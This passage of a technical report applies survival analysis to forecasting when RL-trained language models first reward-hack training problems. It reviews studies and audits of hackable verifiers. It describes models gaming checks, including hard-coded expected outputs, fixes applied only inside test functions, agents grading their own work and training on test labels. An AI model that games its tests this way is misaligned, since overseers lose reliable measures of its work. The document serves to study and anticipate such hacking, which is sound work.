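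Small counts have made published hazard estimates imprecise too. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer medical questions by searching the web and sometimes find the benchmark's answers there. They estimated how much a leaked answer raised the hazard of the agent's first correct prediction. On a benchmark where the agent found leaked answers in 769 turns, the hazard rose by a factor of 2.3 (95% interval 2.0 to 2.5). On a set of 149 harder questions, the agent found leaked answers in only five turns, and the estimated factor was 8.9 (2.5 to 32). With so few leaks, the effect on the harder questions could be barely larger than on the first benchmark or more than ten times as large.

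A penalty on large coefficients makes estimates from sparse data less erratic. The engineer maximizes $\log L-\beta^2/2$ instead of $\log L$. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the ratio probably lies between one-seventh and seven. For the ten problems, the penalty lowers the estimated ratio from 10 to about 3.3. If the hack on D was a false alarm, the penalized estimate is about 4.6 instead of infinite.

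The estimate now depends less on one label and more on the strength of the penalty, which the engineer has to choose. The usual method is to try several strengths and keep the one that predicts best on problems left out of the fit. Problems that share a verifier should stay on the same side of the split, or the test will be too easy. Jiang and colleagues similarly kept all the responses to a question together. Five hacks are too few to choose a penalty this way, however, so the engineer would have to say that the result is partly an assumption.

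### Logistic, Cox and other models

Logistic regression is the more common way to fit a discrete-time hazard. It models the log-odds of the hazard, $\log\bigl(h/(1-h)\bigr)$, instead of the complementary log-log. The two give almost the same answer when hazards are small and every visit has the same number of rollouts. They diverge when group sizes differ. In the ten-problem data, the odds ratio for visible tests is about 12.6. With groups of 64 and the same rates per rollout, the odds ratio would be about 26, but the ratio of rates would still be about 10.

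*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) fitted the logistic version to agents' choices between claiming a small reward and waiting for a larger one. The event was an agent's first claim of the small reward, not a training hack. The data contained 14,025 events in 84,540 trajectories of up to 20 steps from eight models, enough to estimate a separate baseline for each step. Giving the agent the persona of a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of claiming it by 8.65. Hiding the other agents' choices made almost no difference (odds ratio 0.99).

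The pooled regression in their study raises or lowers the hazard for each model but assumes the same pattern over time for all eight. The Kaplan–Meier curves show that the patterns differed. Some models had a nearly flat hazard, some gave in mostly at the start, and others had a second rise late on. The regression is a fair summary of average effects, but it would probably mispredict when a particular model gives in. Pooling training runs of different policies would carry the same risk, so an engineer with enough hacks should let the shape of the baseline hazard differ between policies.

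The Cox model, which Suresh and colleagues describe as the popular choice for survival data, does not specify the baseline. Each time a problem is hacked, the model compares its features with those of all the problems still at risk. The fit therefore depends only on the order of the events, and predicting a probability requires a second step to estimate the baseline. Ties complicate the fit because the order of the tied events is unknown. B and C tie at visit 2, and in a run with three or four visits per problem, hundreds of problems might tie.

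Measuring time in training steps would remove many of the ties. But at any step, most unhacked problems aren't in the batch, and the software will wrongly count them as at risk unless the engineer enters each visit to a problem as its own short interval. The Cox model presumably suits Lyu and colleagues' data better, since a policy can produce junk answers from any of their 14 families at any step.

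The discrete-time model loses little compared with a continuous-time one. If events follow a continuous-time Cox model but we record only the interval in which each occurred, the correct regression is complementary log-log, with the same $\beta$. *Comparing multilevel and Bayesian spatial random effects survival models*, a study of colorectal cancer, also notes that several earlier studies found comparable estimates from discrete-time and continuous-time models.

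Both models assume proportional hazards, meaning that a feature multiplies the hazard (or, in discrete time, the rate) by the same factor throughout training. This assumption could easily fail, because visible tests might matter a lot when the policy is first finding a hard-coded answer by chance, and much less once it has learned to look for shortcuts on every problem.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, found that the proportional hazards assumption failed in conversations with nine language models. Each conversation began with a correct answer, followed by up to eight messages pressing the model to change it. The event was the first wrong answer, and one feature was how much the user's message differed in meaning from the previous one. They tested the assumption with Schoenfeld residuals. For each event, the residual is the feature's value in the conversation where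 the event occurred minus its weighted average across the conversations still at risk. A trend in the residuals over time means that the feature's effect is changing.

The check gave p-values of 0.032 and 0.021 for sharp changes of message in Li and colleagues' two Cox models, and 0.003 for the terms that let the effect of such changes differ between language models. They ran eleven of these tests, so a single value around 0.03 would be weak evidence, but 0.003 is harder to attribute to chance. They therefore treated the hazard ratios for these features as averages over the conversation, which was sensible.

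In the discrete-time model, the engineer can make the same check by adding a term for the feature multiplied by the training step. If its coefficient is clearly different from zero, the term should stay in the model. When there are few hacks, a non-significant coefficient is only weak evidence that the feature's effect is constant. In the first two visits of the ten-problem data, the problems with visible tests had 3 hacks in 9 visits and those with hidden tests had none in 10. In later visits, the problems with visible tests had 1 hack in 2 visits and those with hidden tests had 1 in 13. These counts are too small to tell whether the effect of visible tests doubled, vanished or stayed the same between the two periods.

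Accelerated failure time models describe the time to the event, $T$, directly instead of through the hazard. They take the form $\log T=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ depends on the features, $\varepsilon$ is random and $\sigma$ sets the amount of variation. Each feature stretches or shrinks $T$, so an engineer could report that hidden tests make the first hack take three times as long, which is easier to explain than a hazard ratio. But the model assumes that time is roughly continuous, which is a poor fit when time is counted in only three or four visits. Features that change during the run are also awkward to include. The engineer must also choose a distribution for $\varepsilon$, and a wrong choice biases the forecasts.

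In the conversations that Li and colleagues studied, accelerated failure time models ranked conversations slightly better than Cox models did and had about half the average squared error in their predicted probabilities (0.18 against 0.34). The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the Cox models received the features turn by turn, while the accelerated failure time models received a summary of each conversation. If the summary covers every turn up to the failure, it contains information about how long the conversation lasted, which is what the models are supposed to predict. One of the accelerated failure time models had an error of 0.000 in the final round. More than a third of the conversations in the paper's monitoring test never failed, so the perfect score is probably due partly to how the evaluation treated censored conversations.

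Random survival forests make the fewest assumptions. Each tree splits a random resample of the data into groups whose survival differs as much as possible, and the forest averages the trees' cumulative hazards. A forest can find combinations of features that nobody specified, such as visible tests mattering only for one kind of verifier. It needs many events to do so, and in Li and colleagues' comparison it ranked conversations less accurately than any other method. Suresh and colleagues found that forests beat the Cox model on public medical datasets but sometimes lost to discrete-time methods, and that the best classifier for the discrete-time approach varied by dataset. For a first run with perhaps a few dozen hacks, the penalized complementary log-log regression is the safer choice. A forest makes more sense once an engineer has many runs and thousands of first hacks.

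### Hidden differences between problems and verifiers

Two problems with identical features may still differ in how easy they are to hack. If the hazard model doesn't account for this, the hazard can appear to fall even when each problem's hazard stays the same. For example, if half of 100 problems have a hazard of 40% per visit and the other half have a hazard of 4%, the average hazard at the first visit is 22%, and the model being trained hacks about 22 problems. The easy problems tend to be hacked first, so the average hazard among those not yet hacked drops to 18% at the second visit and 9% by the fifth. An engineer who saw only the average might wrongly conclude that training was making the model less likely to hack.

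A random effect represents such differences without explaining them. The engineer adds two random effects to the log rate, $u$ for the verifier and $w$ for the problem, and assumes that each comes from a distribution centred on zero. Fitting the model estimates the spread of each distribution. In survival analysis, the factor by which a random effect multiplies the hazard is called a frailty.

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a model for several AI agents working on the same task. Each task has a frailty $\theta$, with an average of 1, that raises every agent's survival probability (the probability that it is still unfinished at a given time) to the power $\theta$. If this probability is 0.8 for a task with a frailty of 1, it is 0.64 for a frailty of 2 and 0.89 for a frailty of 0.5. The agents' times are independent once the frailty is known, but while it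 is unknown, one agent's time is evidence about the others'. Training runs can take the place of agents, so that a problem hacked early in one run is more likely to be hacked early in another.

Estimating the problem effect $w$ requires several runs, because a single run gives each problem only one first-hack time. In an example from *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* (Balan and Putter, 2019), the hazards of two groups differ by a factor of 5 for otherwise identical members. When members also differ in hidden ways, the groups look more alike over time, because the most vulnerable members have the event first. A feature whose effect fades over time would produce the same pattern, and with one event per subject, no test can distinguish a fading effect from hidden differences.

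Having several events per group helps, but results from small groups can still be misleading. Balan and Putter simulated data with an effect that faded over time and no hidden differences between groups, using groups of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. A standard test for hidden differences often gave false positives, though less often as the groups grew. By analogy, an engineer with two or three seeds (repeated runs with different random numbers) should be cautious about a large estimated problem effect, especially if the proportional-hazards check also looks doubtful.

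The verifier effect $u$ is easier to estimate, since one run can contain many problems per verifier (about 46 in EleutherAI's later set). The effect is most useful for deciding how far to trust a verifier's record. Suppose the features predict four hacks among one verifier's problems and the model hacks ten, while for another verifier they predict 0.4 and the model hacks one. Both have 2.5 times the expected number. If the frailties follow a gamma distribution with a variance of 0.5, the estimates are roughly $(2+10)/(2+4)=2.0$ for the first verifier and $(2+1)/(2+0.4)=1.25$ for the second. The second verifier's single hack could easily be luck, so its estimate stays nearer to the average.

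A random effect doesn't add information about features that are the same for every problem under a verifier. With 26 verifiers, such a feature has at most 26 independent values, even if there are 1,200 problems. The random effect also doesn't show why hacks cluster. The problems under one verifier may share a weakness, or the first hack may have changed the policy and made the others more likely. To model the second possibility, you also need the history of earlier hacks.

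### Problems that may never be hacked

Some problems may have no loophole that the policy can exploit. The models so far have no place for them: if the rate stays above some positive level, every problem is hacked eventually. A cure model, named after patients whose disease never returns, adds a share $\pi$ of problems that will never have the event:

$$S(t)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,S_u(t),$$

where $S_u(t)$ is the survival probability of the problems that can be hacked. A problem with a recorded hack must belong to that group. An unhacked problem might be safe or might just not have been hacked yet, and its term in the likelihood, $\pi+(1-\pi)S_u(t)$, allows for both.

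A short run contains almost no information about $\pi$. The table below compares two invented pools. In the first, every problem has a hazard of 5% per visit. In the second, half the problems are never hacked and the other half have a hazard of 10% per visit.

| Visits | Unhacked if all are slow | Unhacked if half are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 67% |
| 40 | 13% | 51% |

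After three visits, the gap between the pools is less than one percentage point, while the standard error of the survival estimate is more than one point even with 992 problems. Shared verifiers would make that standard error larger. Cure-model software would still return a value for $\pi$, but it would come mainly from the assumed shape of $S_u$. A flat stretch at the end of a Kaplan–Meier curve is useful evidence only if many problems stay at risk for a long time without a hack. The curve for the ten problems is flat from visit 4 to visit 5, but this reflects just one more clean visit for each of four problems.

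Longer runs are the obvious remedy. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that training on an easier set of coding problems had produced less hacking by step 400. To check whether the hacking was merely late, the researchers extended all of these runs to 800 steps and found nearly identical hacking rates, with no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that hacking had levelled off in those runs, but weaker evidence about individual problems, because a policy that has stopped changing will keep missing the same loopholes, and a different policy might find them.

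An audit can help where more training can't. If an engineer finds a working exploit by hand, that problem belongs to the hackable group whether or not the model has hacked it, and a few dozen such problems would help to estimate $S_u$. If the audit finds nothing, the problem may still be hackable. Davidov and colleagues give the example of an unsafe response with a probability of one in a million, which ten samples per prompt will almost certainly miss. For each prompt, their method gives a number of responses that will probably pass before the first unsafe one, with a guaranteed error rate across prompts. It doesn't try to decide whether the prompt is safe. The guarantee requires prompts drawn independently from the same distribution, so it wouldn't apply directly to problems that affect one another through training.

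Forecasts over a short horizon depend much less on the cure share $\pi$. The two pools in the table differ enormously at visit 40, but for a problem still unhacked after visit 3, their hazards at visit 4 are 5.0% and 4.2%. An engineer planning the next few visits can therefore leave $\pi$ out of the model. Under either model, three clean visits are not enough to certify a problem as safe for a much longer run.

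## Choosing problem features that predict hacking

A hazard model can include any set of problem features, but a first run may contain only a few dozen hacks. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per coefficient, so 40 hacks would support about four features. The engineer has to choose them largely on outside evidence, which is indirect because most of it comes from comparing whole training runs or finished models, and very little from comparing problems within one run.

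### How often the untrained model already hacks

Training can't reinforce a hack that the model never samples. The first candidate feature is therefore the initial hack rate, the share of the untrained model's rollouts on a problem that are hacks. This rate directly affects the hazard. With 16 rollouts per visit, an initial rate of 0.16% gives a hazard of 2.5% at the first visit and a rate of 1.56% gives 22%, if training hasn't changed the rate by then. If training later multiplied the rate on every problem by the same factor, the logarithm of the initial rate would have a coefficient of 1 in the regression.

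In Prime Intellect's planted-word runs, the more often the model used a word before training, the sooner that word took over its forest stories. The runs used Llama 3.2 1B with a batch size of 128.

| Word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
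| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

According to the post, each doubling of the initial rate saves about 3 to 5 steps above a rate of 1%, and fewer below that. The first claim fits the table, where "forgotten" started 2.3 doublings above "midnight" and took 7 fewer steps, or 3 per doubling. ("Whisper" adds little, since it had passed the threshold before training began.) The second claim doesn't fit, because "midnight" started 2.3 doublings above "copper" and took 27 fewer steps, or about 12 per doubling. The relationship looks flat only between "copper" and "ocean". "Tuesday" had half the initial rate of "copper" and needed at least 55 more steps.

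A constant saving per doubling is what we'd expect if the odds of using the word grew by the same factor $g$ at every step. Starting from odds of $o_0$, the word would reach half the stories after

$$T=\frac{\log(1/o_0)}{\log g}$$

steps. The times for "midnight" and "forgotten" both imply growth of about 25% per step. For "copper" and "ocean" the figure is about 13%, and for "Tuesday" about 7%. Rare words probably grow more slowly at first because many batches don't contain them. If a batch was 128 stories, the chance that none of them mentioned "Tuesday" at its initial rate was 82%, compared with 13% for "midnight", and a batch without the word gives training nothing to reinforce. The post also describes an early search phase, which is plausible, but a search phase should make the relationship steeper at low rates.

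The data are too limited to determine the shape. All six initial rates are multiples of 1 in 640, so they may come from 640 stories, of which one contained "Tuesday", two "copper" and three "ocean". One story in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.004% and 0.9%. The post mentions no repeated runs, so each time seems to come from a single run. The "Tuesday" result suggests that training can amplify a hack that appears about once in 640 responses. But a run of 12,800 stories would probably never sample a hack with a rate of one in a million, so the result doesn't establish the post's conclusion that no hack is too rare for training to amplify.

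By the same arithmetic, the first hack can come long before hacking takes over. With an 18% chance per step, the first story to mention "Tuesday" would appear after five or six steps on average, but fewer than half the stories mentioned it by step 100. The initial rate probably affects first-hack times mainly by setting the chance that a hack is sampled. It predicts run-level onsets less reliably, since Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial rate doesn't necessarily bring an earlier onset.

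### How hard the honest task is

Under a pass/fail verifier, GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly on problems where honest attempts fail, because a rollout gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group to be accepted. This effect begins only once the model has sampled a hack. Difficulty could also affect when the first hack occurs, if a model that can't find an honest solution is more inclined to look for another way to pass.

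Experiments on finished models support the second effect. Two papers made tasks harder while keeping the available hacks the same, so a difference in loopholes can't explain their results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* allowed fewer guesses in Wordle and added disks or shuffles to two puzzles. Across five difficulty levels and five models, the hack rate rose with difficulty in most combinations of model and game, though each combination was played only ten times per level. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lengthened the honest work from a median of 12 tool calls to 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0% on the standard tasks to 1.8% on the harder ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.2%.

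Prime Intellect ran a second set of experiments on difficulty during training. The model wrote short texts under formatting rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences, and received a hidden reward for using the word "silver". When a text had to pass every rule, the visible reward stayed near zero and "silver" appeared in half the texts within 38 steps. When only the easiest rule counted, or any one rule was enough, almost every text got full marks from the start, and the word took 47 and 51 steps to reach half the texts. When the score was an average over the rules and the model could gradually improve it, the word took 58 steps in one version and 77 in another.

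According to the post, this happens because the visible and hidden rewards compete. If all the texts get the same visible score, only the hidden word distinguishes them, so it determines the whole update. In a further run that fits this explanation, Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains. The word spread more readily, apparently because the rule made the visible reward so hard to improve.

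The explanation is sensible, but the timings are weak evidence for it. The slowest run with a stuck score and the fastest run with an improvable one are only 7 steps apart, while the two improvable runs differ by 19. Each timing again seems to come from a single run. In a separate test of prompts, the same model took 64 steps with no system message. If that run had the same settings as the 58-step one, chance alone can move the onset by at least 6 steps.

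The half of the finding about very easy problems probably doesn't carry over to ordinary coding problems. Prime Intellect added the hidden reward on top of the visible one, so a text that already had full marks could still score higher by including the word. With a pass/fail verifier, a hack can't raise the reward of a program that already passes honestly. Very hard problems should therefore be risky under both kinds of reward, and very easy ones only where exploiting the flaw adds reward beyond full marks.

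Other evidence complicates even the simpler claim that harder problems are riskier. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight finished models three times on each of 20 coding tasks, and used the spread of rewards on each task as a proxy for its difficulty. The two tasks with no hacking attempts had some of the smallest spreads, and more models tended to attempt hacks on tasks with larger spreads. A large spread means that models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, so these tasks were at the edge of their ability, where Prime Intellect found the slowest takeovers. Khalifa and colleagues found less hacking on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval set for every model they trained, and suggest that hacks are harder to carry out on harder problems. In their training runs, cheating began at about the time the true reward levelled off or fell. A model might start to cheat because honest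 progress has stopped, but the cheating could also have stopped the progress.

The engineer can therefore split the honest pass rate into three bands (almost never, sometimes, almost always), each with its own coefficient. Fitting difficulty as a single linear term would be a mistake. The engineer has to measure the pass rate with a secure verifier, because the flawed one would make a problem that the untrained model already hacks look easy.

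### The type of loophole

Some flaws take a policy much longer to find than others. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in a language-model judge, distinguish discoverability, or how soon hacking begins, from exploitability, or how fast it grows afterwards. They expected early onsets for features that already tended to appear in good answers, because training that rewards the good answers would reinforce the feature too. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps:

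$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{P(B\mid T)\,/\,\bigl(1-P(B\mid T)\bigr)}{P(B\mid \neg T)\,/\,\bigl(1-P(B\mid \neg T)\bigr)}.$$

$B$ means that the answer has the planted feature, and $T$ means that the clean judge scores it above 0.5. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones had the feature, the odds ratio would be 0.25/0.11, or 2.25.

| Planted feature | Prompts | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
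| Self-praise | Instruction-following | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Healthcare | 0.57 | 460 |
| Three-part format | Instruction-following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | Healthcare | 0.91 | 91 |
| Friendly tone | Healthcare | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Instruction-following | 1.09 | 116 |

Low ratios go with late onsets (rank correlation −0.83), but six unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The two lowest ratios also both come from self-praise runs, and among the other four runs the correlation is only −0.4. The table leaves out the two set-ups that showed no hacking (a friendly tone in the instruction-following answers and a fixed format in the healthcare answers), and the paper gives no odds ratios for them.

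Wang and colleagues retrained two of the set-ups with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5, and report that lower odds ratios still meant later onsets, but their figures show the opposite. With the 0.3 bonus, the three-part format had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while the healthcare words had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133. With the 1.0 bonus, the format had a ratio of 0.95 and an onset at step 262, while the healthcare words had a ratio of 0.87 and an onset at step 70. The odds ratio may be worth recording, but it shouldn't replace a better-supported feature. It's also available only after training has begun, and only for a shortcut the engineer already knows about.

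Their evidence on exploitability is more convincing. They asked the untrained model for each feature in 300 trials. It succeeded in 100% of trials with the chosen words, 99% with the tone, 95% with self-praise and 66% with the three-part format. The format was also the only feature that spread slowly after its onset. Its share of answers took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whichever bonus they used. Evidently, a larger bonus can't make up for the model's difficulty in producing a shortcut.

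An engineer can run the same test on a coding exploit by telling the model about the flaw and counting how often the model succeeds in using it. A model that often fails even when told about the flaw is unlikely to exploit it by accident, so a low success rate should predict a late first hack. However, Wang and colleagues tested how hacking grows, not when it starts.

The number of reasoning steps an exploit requires also seems to affect how soon a model finds it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a hint that served as a loophole. In one version the model could use the hint directly, and in the others it needed one, two or three extra hops of reasoning. With the direct hint, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Each extra hop delayed the hack but did not prevent it, and all four versions ended with nearly the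 same reward. An engineer can count the steps an exploit needs by reading the verifier, and can also record the exploit's type, since EleutherAI's 26 types are unlikely to be equally easy to find.

Prompt wording can make a loophole easier to find, sometimes when the author intends the opposite. Prime Intellect told a 1B model not to write about metals or metallic colours, without mentioning "silver". The word took over in 41 steps, compared with 64 when there was no system message. For a 3B model, it took 53 steps with the prohibition and 66 without a system message. When the prompt instead permitted optimizing for any scoring pattern, the word took over at step 51 in the 1B model but not within 100 steps in the 3B model. Prime Intellect suggests that naming a topic, even to prohibit it, can make a model more likely to write about it, at least if the model is small. Each condition had only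 one run, so the results justify recording whether a prompt mentions the tests or the scoring, but not assuming which way the effect goes.

### What the task lets the model control

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 finished models one session on each of 38 research tasks. In 18 tasks, the agent had to build a specific artifact, such as fast code. The other 20 were open-ended research pipelines, in which the agent could also shape the evaluation and the report. Nobody told the agents to hack. They hacked 30.5% of the time on the pipelines and 2.9% on the artifact tasks.

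Huang and colleagues found that all 17 models hacked at least three tasks, and that task structure explained much more of the variation in hacking than the choice of model. General ability was a poor predictor, with a rank correlation of only 0.11 between a model's hacking rate and its score on a broad intelligence index.

The category is too coarse to be a good feature, because the pipelines differ from the other tasks in several ways at once. Based on the individual cases, an engineer could instead use separate yes/no features for whether the model can read the expected answers, edit the scoring code, or report its own result. On a task that asked for a certified model, every agent that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. On a text-classification task, models trained on the test labels. Huang and colleagues could identify the step where the hacking began for 51 of the hacks,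 and they linked 27 of these to something the agent had just seen, such as exposed labels or a lenient scoring rule.

The gap doesn't show when hacks would appear during training, because the models' weights were fixed and each model had one attempt per task. A model in training might find the exposed labels on its first visit to a problem and a subtler hack on its fortieth, or it might keep using the labels because they already earn full reward. The columns are also useless in a training set where every problem gives the model the same permissions.

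### What an audit finds before training

The most direct way to estimate a problem's risk is to look for wrong answers that its verifier accepts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, did this for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds roughly a hundred more tests per exercise. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from a 1.5-billion-parameter model before training it. He defined an exercise's leakiness as the share of programs that failed the added tests, counting only programs that passed the original ones. He then trained the model five times on 250 of the exercises, for 400 steps each, with the original tests as the reward.

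The audit predicted well which exercises would reward wrong code during training. Across exercises, leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded rollouts that failed the additional tests, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. On the 77 exercises the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. With two other small models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

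However, the audit mostly predicted accidental passes. The share of rewarded rollouts that failed the additional tests was at its usual level from the first steps and didn't grow. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, and a scan for signs of deliberate hacking found none. Zhang's closer check confirmed only about half of the failures as wrong code, and many of the rest came from faults in the additional tests. Leakiness is therefore good evidence of exposure, but nobody has shown that it predicts when a model discovers a hack.

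The score is also unreliable on hard problems, where few programs pass. One exercise had a leakiness of zero, but more than half of its rewarded rollouts failed the additional tests. That zero was based on a single passing program, so it is compatible with a true leakiness of up to 98%. The table of features should include the number of passing programs, so that a zero from one program counts less than a zero from sixteen.

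*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used stronger models as attackers. The audit covered 49 tasks from two projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For each task, the attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, which is the fix the project's developers adopted. It then proposed up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

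Rajan ran the patches in each task's own software environment and compared every passing patch with the gold patch, partly by running both on 6 to 12 inputs chosen to expose differences. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch. Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing patches for 14 tasks, but on three of them the only passing patches were the real fix. Counting those three as hackable would have raised the rate from 22.4% to 28.6%.

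| Attacker | Hackable tasks out of 49 | Difference on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, one run | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 28, 29, 28 (57.8%) | 12, 11, 9 (21.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold excerpt, three runs | 14, 18, 15 (32.0%) | 5, 7, 3 (10.2%) |

Some of the exploits were blatant. One applied the fix only inside two named test functions, and another returned hard-coded text that the test expected. Others may be legitimate alternative fixes that differ from the gold patch on unusual inputs, so the last column is the safer measure.

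The tests were identical in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests, as Rajan points out. A stronger attacker more than doubled the rate, and withholding 30 lines of the answer cut it almost in half. Even with the same attacker and prompt, different runs found different tasks. The three runs with the excerpt each found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but 35 in total. An engineer should record which attacker produced each score and what it could see, and shouldn't mix scores from different attackers in one column.

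The best attacker for a forecast is one that resembles the policy. Zhang's method meets this standard at the start of training because the attacker is the policy itself. A stronger attacker is more useful for a long run because the policy may learn to find exploits that it can't find yet.

A clean audit doesn't rule out wrong answers from other models. Rajan's single-attempt attacks hacked 9 of 112 tasks in a newer benchmark, DeepSWE. He then checked 1,344 passing patches by leading models on the 103 tasks not already fixed or excluded, probably the ones the attack had failed to hack. Model reviewers confirmed 12 patches on 8 tasks as wrong. Hackable tasks don't always produce many hacks either. Among 873 patches that had passed their tests in an open coding agent's training data, reviewers judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. No person labeled these cases, so both counts depend on the models'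 judgement.

Rajan also tested whether models pass hackable tasks more often. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Not all of this gap should be treated as undeserved credit. A task can be shown to be hackable only if one of the attacker's patches passes, so the hackable label partly measures how easy the tests are to pass. Sonnet 5.5 passed only 32 tasks by any means, including all 28 it hacked, and comparing all 32 with other tasks of the same rated difficulty gives nearly the same gap, 27.1 points.

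To separate the effect of weak tests from that of difficulty, Rajan compared the hackable tasks with random selections that contained the same number of passable tasks. For a single attacker run, 9% of the random selections produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. For tasks that the attacker had hacked in at least two of three runs, the figure was 1.4%. Weak tests seem to raise pass rates, but most of the gap is there because the tasks were passable. A hazard model that includes an audit flag should also include the honest pass rate, or the flag's coefficient will absorb some of the effect of difficulty.

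### From whole runs to single problems

The relationships reported by Prime Intellect and by Wang and colleagues come from comparing separate runs. Every prompt in a run had the same planted flaw, and the flaw or the task changed only between runs. Problems within a run share a policy, so their first-hack times can follow quite different patterns from those seen between runs.

Two problems with the same loophole might have initial hack rates of 2% and 0.2%. With 16 rollouts per visit, their hazards at the first visit would be 28% and 3%. In separate runs, the second problem would probably stay unhacked for much longer. In a shared run, training may reinforce a hack on the first problem and raise the rate on the second, so that the model hacks the second at its next visit. The initial rate would then have a much smaller effect when comparing problems within a run than when comparing separate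 runs. If the two loopholes were unrelated, the effect might stay as large as it was at the start.

Inferring the behaviour of individuals from differences between groups is called the ecological fallacy. To avoid it, the engineer can use the published results to choose which features to record and to predict the likely direction of each effect, but should estimate the coefficients from per-problem records. For instance, Prime Intellect's figure of 3 to 5 steps per doubling is not suitable for use in a forecast for a coding problem.

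Most of the candidate features are available before training starts, though their costs differ widely.

| Feature | Cost | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Initial hack rate | High for rare hacks: 256 rollouts on each of 992 problems is about 254,000 | Before training |
| Honest pass rate | Low with a secure verifier, since the same rollouts will do | Before training, then at each visit |
| Exploit type and number of steps it needs | One reading of each verifier | Before training, for known flaws |
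| Success when told to use the exploit | A few hundred rollouts per exploit | Before training, for known flaws |
| Odds ratio between a shortcut and good answers | Labels for early rollouts | After the first few dozen steps |
| Access to answers, scoring code or reporting | One reading of each environment's permissions | Before training |
| Leakiness on the model's own samples | 16 rollouts per problem and a stricter test suite | Before training |
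| Hackability by a stronger attacker | About 14 dollars in model calls for Rajan's 49 tasks, plus computing time | Before training, with repeats as attackers improve |

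## Estimating risk before a problem has been hacked

A problem's initial hack rate is hard to measure when hacks are rare. An engineer may sample a problem hundreds of times and see no hacks. Entering zero as the rate would be a mistake, because a rate too low to show up in the sample may still be high enough to produce a hack during training.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose that each of $n$ independent rollouts has a probability $p$ of being a hack. The chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$, and the usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

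$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The table gives the bound for four sample sizes, with the chance of a hack that it still allows at 16 rollouts per visit.

| Clean rollouts | Upper bound per rollout | Within one visit | Within five visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% | 98% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 17% | 61% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 4.6% | 21% |
| 24,000 | 0.012% | 0.2% | 1% |

After 1,024 clean rollouts, the larger of Deng and colleagues' two sample sizes, the chance of a hack within five visits could still be as high as 21%. This figure assumes that training never changes the policy. The true risk may be far lower, but the sample is too small to establish that.

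Clean samples from a pool of problems are stronger evidence. If 992 problems have 1,024 clean rollouts each, the bound of 0.29% applies to the sum of their hack rates, so the untrained model would have at most a 4.6% chance of hacking anything in its first pass through the pool. This holds only if every problem sampled had no hacks. If all 992 problems had a hack rate of 0.1%, about 356 of them would still have only clean rollouts by luck, and an engineer who selected those afterwards would have problems exactly as risky as the rest.

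The bound also applies only to the policy that produced the sample, so it may not hold later in training. In a fine-tuning experiment by EleutherAI, the model made 64 attempts at each of 62 problems and hacked none of them at checkpoints 1, 6 and 15. Finding no hacks in a sample of that size bounds the average hack rate at about 0.08%. The measured rate then rose to 0.1% at checkpoint 25, 4% at checkpoint 44 and 33% at checkpoint 76. This model was learning from examples of exploits, so its hack rate probably rose faster than it would in most training runs.

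An engineer could update the bound by sampling again during the run, but 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems is about a million rollouts. Training at Deng and colleagues' default batch size uses about that many in 4,000 steps.

### Starting the model on the way to a hack

Importance sampling can need far fewer rollouts. The engineer takes the opening words of some reasoning that might lead to a hack, has the model continue from there, and checks whether the result is a hack. Hacks are now more common than they would naturally be, so the engineer gives each one a weight to correct for this. For one problem and $m$ attempts, the estimated hack rate is

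$$\hat p=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}.$$

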